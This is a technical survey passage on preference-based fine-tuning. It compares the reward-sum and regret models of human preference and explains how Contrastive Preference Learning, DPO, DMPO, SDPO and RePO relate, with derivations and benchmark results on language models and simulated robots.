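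Accurate token rewards should help reinforcement learning, so training with them is a practical test of their accuracy. Gao and colleagues ran GRPO with rewards from an answer checker, then added token rewards from each model. Adding DPO's token rewards changed average accuracy on mathematics by −0.5, +0.8, +0.3 and −1.0 points for the four base models, in the order of the table. Adding IPVRM's raised it by 1.8, 2.8, 0.5 and 0.1 points.

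Chen and colleagues obtained a similar result when they replaced a single score per response with DPO's token rewards. Average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.3 points with PPO and fell by 1.0 with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their own token-level reward model, which learns from the same comparisons but does not also have to generate text, raised accuracy by 5.9 points with PPO and 4.7 with REINFORCE.

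## Sequential preference learning, with DPO as the one-step case

The token-level derivation works for text because the chosen token determines the next state, both responses start from the same prompt, and both run to their end. Comparisons of robot movements, conversations or tool-using agents often lack one or more of these features. Whether we can still fit a policy directly to preferences then depends on what we assume people compare.

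### Reward sums and regret

Preference data for longer decision processes usually consist of pairs of segments. A segment $\xi$ is a run of states and actions, $(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_k,a_k)$, such as two seconds of a robot arm's movement. It may start and stop anywhere.

The older account, which Christiano and colleagues used, assumes that people compare the sums of the rewards in the two segments. The regret account keeps the logistic function but replaces each reward with the optimal advantage, $A^*=Q^*-V^*$:

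$$p(\xi\succ\xi')=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\xi}A^*(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\xi'}A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The negative of each sum is the regret, the amount that the segment's choices cost relative to optimal behaviour. (Papers often discount later steps by a factor $\gamma$, which is 1 here unless stated.)

The two accounts can disagree when neither of two segments reaches the goal. Suppose a robot starts three steps from the goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives. One segment takes it two steps towards the goal, and the other takes it two steps away. Both have a reward sum of −2, so the older account predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred.

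From the starting point, the lowest possible total cost is 3. The robot that moved towards the goal can still achieve this, so its regret is 0. The other robot has already incurred a cost of 2 and is now five steps from the goal, so its total cost will be at least 7 and its regret is 4. The regret account predicts that people prefer the first path 98% of the time.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the regret account in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and found that it described human preferences better than reward sums did. They left tests with deep learning to later work. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that reward sums remain attractive because they make learning a reward function simpler.

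Assuming the wrong account of how people form preferences may do little harm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. In the corridor, each step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and each step away has −2, so a robot that maximises this "reward" still goes to the goal.

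### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the regret account to train a policy without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, CPL, relies on the relation from the previous section that $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the optimal advantage. This relation concerns the choice between actions in a single state, so it holds even when chance affects the next state. Substituting it into the regret account gives the loss

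$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(\xi_w,\xi_l)}\bigg[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{\xi_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-\beta\sum_{\xi_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\bigg]$$

This log-ratio version appears in an appendix. The main version has no reference policy. Its objective has an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, so the optimal advantage is $\beta\log\pi^*$ and the loss uses only the policy's log-probabilities.

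Neither version needs a partition function to cancel, because the policy's probabilities add up to one in every state, which fixes the level of the advantages there. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if people choose according to the regret account. This is possible because comparing two segments that differ only in their last action reveals the difference between those two actions' advantages. Since the probabilities must add up to one, these differences determine each advantage.

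With limited data, CPL has the same weakness as DPO on actions that nobody compared. In an example from Hejna and colleagues, people compare only two of three actions and prefer each equally often, so the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) have the same loss.

Their fix multiplies the losing segment's sum by a constant $\lambda$ below 1, so low log-probabilities on both segments no longer cancel. In the main version with $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second.

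### The reduction to DPO

An appendix to the CPL paper derives DPO as a special case. In the notation used here, the steps are:

1. The definition of $Q^*$ gives $A^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]-V^*(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state.
2. With a single decision there is no next state, so $A^*(s,a)=r(s,a)-V^*(s)$.
3. Both options start from the same state, the prompt $x$, so both advantages contain $-V^*(x)$.
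4. The regret account uses the difference between the advantages, which is $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. Preferences therefore follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and the two accounts coincide.
5. For the KL-regularised objective, the reward is the implicit reward plus $V^*(x)$, which cancels as before and leaves the DPO loss.

In the running example at $\beta=1$, the advantages of A, B and C equal their implicit rewards, −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. $Q^*$ excludes the KL penalty for the current choice, so C can have a positive advantage even though no policy can outperform the optimal one.

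DPO is a special case of the log-ratio version of CPL, not of the main version. For one decision, the main version fits differences between log-probabilities, while DPO fits differences between log-ratios. On the running example, the main version gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, while DPO gives 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The two versions agree when the reference policy is uniform.

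The reduction holds for a single decision, but it can also hold for several. If each token is an action and the segments are complete responses to the same prompt, the token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the log-ratio version of CPL is the DPO loss for responses of any length. The two accounts predict the same choices for such data, so DPO's success with complete responses cannot show which account describes people better.

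### What remains under the reward-sum account

To see when the accounts differ, solve step 1 for the reward and add up over a segment of $k$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}r(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{k}A^*(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_1)-V^*(s_{k+1})+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

The last sum measures luck, or how much better or worse each new state was than expected. It is zero when transitions are deterministic. The value of the final state is zero when the segment ends the episode, and the value of the starting state cancels when both segments start in the same state. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* finds that the two accounts agree under these conditions.

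In the corridor, the two segments start in the same state, but one ends one step from the goal and the other ends five steps away. The values of those final states differ by 4, as do the segments' regrets. If people compared reward sums, a loss that used only the log-ratios would leave out this difference in final-state values.

**Random transitions.** Suppose an agent can answer a question from memory, for a reward of 1, or run a search and report what it finds. The search succeeds 20% of the time, for a reward of 10, and otherwise earns 0, so its average reward is 2. If the reference policy picks each option half the time and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy searches with probability 0.731.

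If annotators compare rewards, a successful search beats the answer from memory almost every time, and a failed search beats it 27% of the time. Overall, searching wins 41.5% of comparisons. The agent chose to search in both cases, so the log-ratio is the same whether the search succeeds or fails. DPO therefore fits the overall win rate, and the trained policy searches with probability 0.415. This is less often than the reference policy, although searching has twice the average reward of answering from memory.

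The missing luck terms are $10-2=8$ for a successful search and $0-2=-2$ for a failed one. Two-stage RLHF can avoid this error because a reward model that takes the search results as input can learn rewards of 10, 0 and 1, and reinforcement learning then averages over the outcomes.

The regret account has no luck terms or leftover values because it compares each action only with the alternatives in the same state. Annotators who judge by regret prefer searching 73.1% of the time, whatever the search finds, and CPL recovers the optimal policy.

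This is a strong assumption about people. An annotator who sees a failed search beside a correct answer must still usually prefer the search, knowing that it was a good choice at the time. Annotators must also act as if they knew the value of every state and any discount factor. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that the discount factor would be hard to communicate.

The log-ratio version assumes even more, because its values depend on $\beta$ and on a reference policy that the annotators may never have seen. If annotators compare only the first words "Light" and "Just" in the two-token example, the predicted share who prefer "Light" is 80% at $\beta=10$ and 87% at $\beta=0.1$, although the annotators are the same. This dependence disappears when they compare complete responses to the same prompt.

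### Multi-turn chat and tool use

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, train models to solve math problems with a code interpreter. In each turn, the model writes reasoning and code, and the interpreter returns the output. Preferences compare complete solutions to the same problem, so the starting values cancel and the final values are zero.

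The probability of a whole solution is the product of the model's probabilities for its own turns and the environment's probabilities for its outputs. The environment's probabilities are the same under the trained policy and the reference policy, so they cancel in the ratio of the two. Xiong and colleagues therefore mask the interpreter's output, leaving its tokens out of the loss. Without the mask, the loss would treat the language model's predictions of that output as choices the model had made.

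Masking does not remove the luck terms. In Xiong and colleagues' derivation, randomness in the environment adds a bias term, which is zero when the same code always produces the same output. This is mostly true of a code interpreter.

The labels showed only whether the final answer was right. With this training, a supervised Gemma-1.1 model with 7 billion parameters solved 83.9% of GSM8K problems, up from 77.5%. On MATH, a harder set of problems, its score rose by 5.1 points to 51.2%. A Gemma-2 model with 9 billion parameters gained less, adding 2.2 points on GSM8K to reach 86.3% and 3.5 points on MATH to reach 54.5%. Because the baselines are supervised models, these gains reflect the whole method, not the mask alone.

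A chat with a person fits this approach less well. A developer can mask the user's messages, but when the model asks the same question about a headache, one user may give a helpful reply and another a vague one. If annotators judge the finished conversation, the model gets credit or blame for that difference.

Some methods that Xiong and colleagues review apply ordinary DPO to single steps instead of whole solutions. They fix the opening of a solution and compare two possible next steps, so both steps start from the same state. The labels still have to reflect where each step can lead, because a step usually earns no reward of its own.

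**Changing the penalty.** Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, start from the observation that the partition function depends on the state. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the policy visits each state–action pair, instead of changes in its choice of action within each state. If $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of visits to a pair, the formula for the optimum becomes

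$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

with a single $Z$ for all states. A trajectory of $T$ steps contributes $T$ copies of $\beta\log Z$, so trajectories of different lengths leave a remainder. DMPO divides each trajectory's discounted reward sum by the sum of its discount weights, which leaves one copy on each side to cancel. The unknown probabilities of the environment's responses cancel too, because they are the same under both policies, so no text from the environment enters the loss.

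The resulting loss weights early actions more heavily. With $\gamma=0.9$ and three turns, the weights on the log-ratios are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights approach 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

However, the formula can give a policy that is impossible to achieve. In the two-token example at $\beta=1$, the model would have to write "reflects" or "scatters" 4.6 times as often as "Light", even though "Light" must come before either word. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unattainable when each state contains the whole history, and describe their loss as a good approximation. Changing the penalty is also unnecessary for complete trajectories in a deterministic environment, because the ordinary values telescope regardless of the trajectories' lengths.

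*SDPO* (2025), which applies preference learning to social dialogue, criticises DMPO for applying the discount factor twice and for normalising by length without a rigorous proof. SDPO instead selects segments with equal numbers of turns from the better and worse conversations, so the copies of $\beta\log Z$ cancel without normalisation. But it keeps the formula for visits, so it still has the problem of impossible policies.

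Shi and colleagues also describe CPL as limited to pairs of equal length. The algebra does not require equal lengths, since CPL has no partition function to cancel. When actions are discrete, however, unequal lengths bias its main version, because each additional action has a log-probability of at most zero and so tends to lower the longer segment's score.

Shani and colleagues (2024) take a different approach to chat in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. According to Xiong and colleagues, the paper allows general preferences, which need not come from any reward function. It optimises the policy with a method based on mirror descent, which improves a policy in steps while limiting how far each step moves it. This method does not write a trajectory's reward as a log-ratio, so it avoids the problem of leftover values in the DPO substitution.

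### CPL on simulated robots

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL in 2023 on six manipulation tasks from MetaWorld, a simulated robotics benchmark. They collected behaviour from policies that succeeded about half the time, cut it into segments of 64 steps and generated labels from a well-trained policy's estimate of regret. The main comparison method, P-IQL, fitted a reward model to the same labels and then ran an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm.

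CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policies received numerical descriptions of the scene and each segment appeared in only one comparison. With images and one comparison per segment, CPL and P-IQL performed similarly on most tasks. CPL had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL had 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours.

The labels followed the regret account exactly, so these results show that CPL works when its assumption holds. Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL with 100 or 500 human preferences on two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops. The third method in the table, Preference Transformer, combines a transformer-based reward model with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as P-IQL.

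| Task and source of behaviour | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly the best method on one task and clearly the worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels for the task where it did worst did not follow the regret account, because a single person had labelled the data using rules planned in advance. Because there were so few labels, they also trained a separate model to predict preferences between whole segments and used it to generate more comparisons, so this experiment does not test the simple form of CPL.

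*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) builds on the log-ratio version by adding labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe. Its method, PRESA, fits the preferences subject to a constraint that favours safe segments, without learning separate reward and cost models.

### Regret-based training of language models

CPL measures regret on the assumption that behaviour after each action is optimal. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judging unfinished text imagine how it will probably continue, and that the continuation may be poor. Their method, RePO, therefore defines regret using the policy $\mu$ that generated the text:

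$$V^*(s_t)-Q^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\beta\,D_t$$

Here $Q^{\mu}$ is the value of taking the action and then following $\mu$. The term $D_t$ is the expected sum, over the later steps, of the KL divergences of $\mu$ from the optimal policy. As in CPL, no unknown state values remain.

When annotators compare the first words "Light" and "Just", CPL predicts at $\beta=1$ that "Light" wins 82% of the time. If annotators expect the reference policy to finish the sentence, the value of "Light" falls from 1.523 to 1.4, which is the average reward of its continuations. RePO then predicts that "Light" wins 80% of the time. A single decision has no continuation, so $D_t$ is zero and RePO also reduces to DPO.

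In training, RePO estimates $D_t$ from the rest of the observed response. RePO_det, a variant for data without recorded probabilities from $\mu$, treats $\mu$ as always producing the observed text. Both versions add the average log-probability of the later tokens to each token's score, and RePO also subtracts their average log-probability under $\mu$. The recorded log-probabilities under $\mu$ are constants, so for a given pair they affect the size of the gradient but not its direction.

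As printed, the loss also gives late tokens much more weight. DPO gives every token a weight of 1. In a response of 100 tokens, the printed loss adds about 5.2 to the weight of the last token and nothing to that of the first.

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The table compares RePO with DPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO learns from individual responses labelled good or bad and does not use regret. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates, and MATH scores are percentages of problems solved.

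| Test and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, 1.7B | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| Arena-Hard, 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard, 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| MATH, 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH, 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO in every row, but KTO matched or beat RePO in most. When Kim and colleagues repeated the mathematics tests with random sampling and five seeds, KTO scored higher than RePO on MATH, by 54.0 to 52.6 with the smaller model and 66.7 to 63.8 with the larger one. A method can therefore improve greatly on DPO without the regret account.

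The settings of the mathematics comparison also favoured RePO. Kim and colleagues tuned only their own methods for it, and trained them at ten times the learning rate of the others. With the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO scores 56.7 on MATH in the main comparison but 63.7 in a later experiment, where RePO leads by 1.8 points instead of 8.9.

That later experiment tested whether RePO already favours complete solutions over unfinished ones. Kim and colleagues removed the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added about 30,000 pairs in which the complete version was preferred. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.2 and 3.4 points for the two DPO models but changed by only −0.2 and +0.4 for the RePO models. They conclude that the regret account builds in this preference. The additional weight on late tokens, which include the final answer, could also explain the result.

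In the main experiments, a judge model scored complete responses or a program checked them. These experiments included no human comparisons of unfinished text, where the reward-sum and regret accounts make different predictions.
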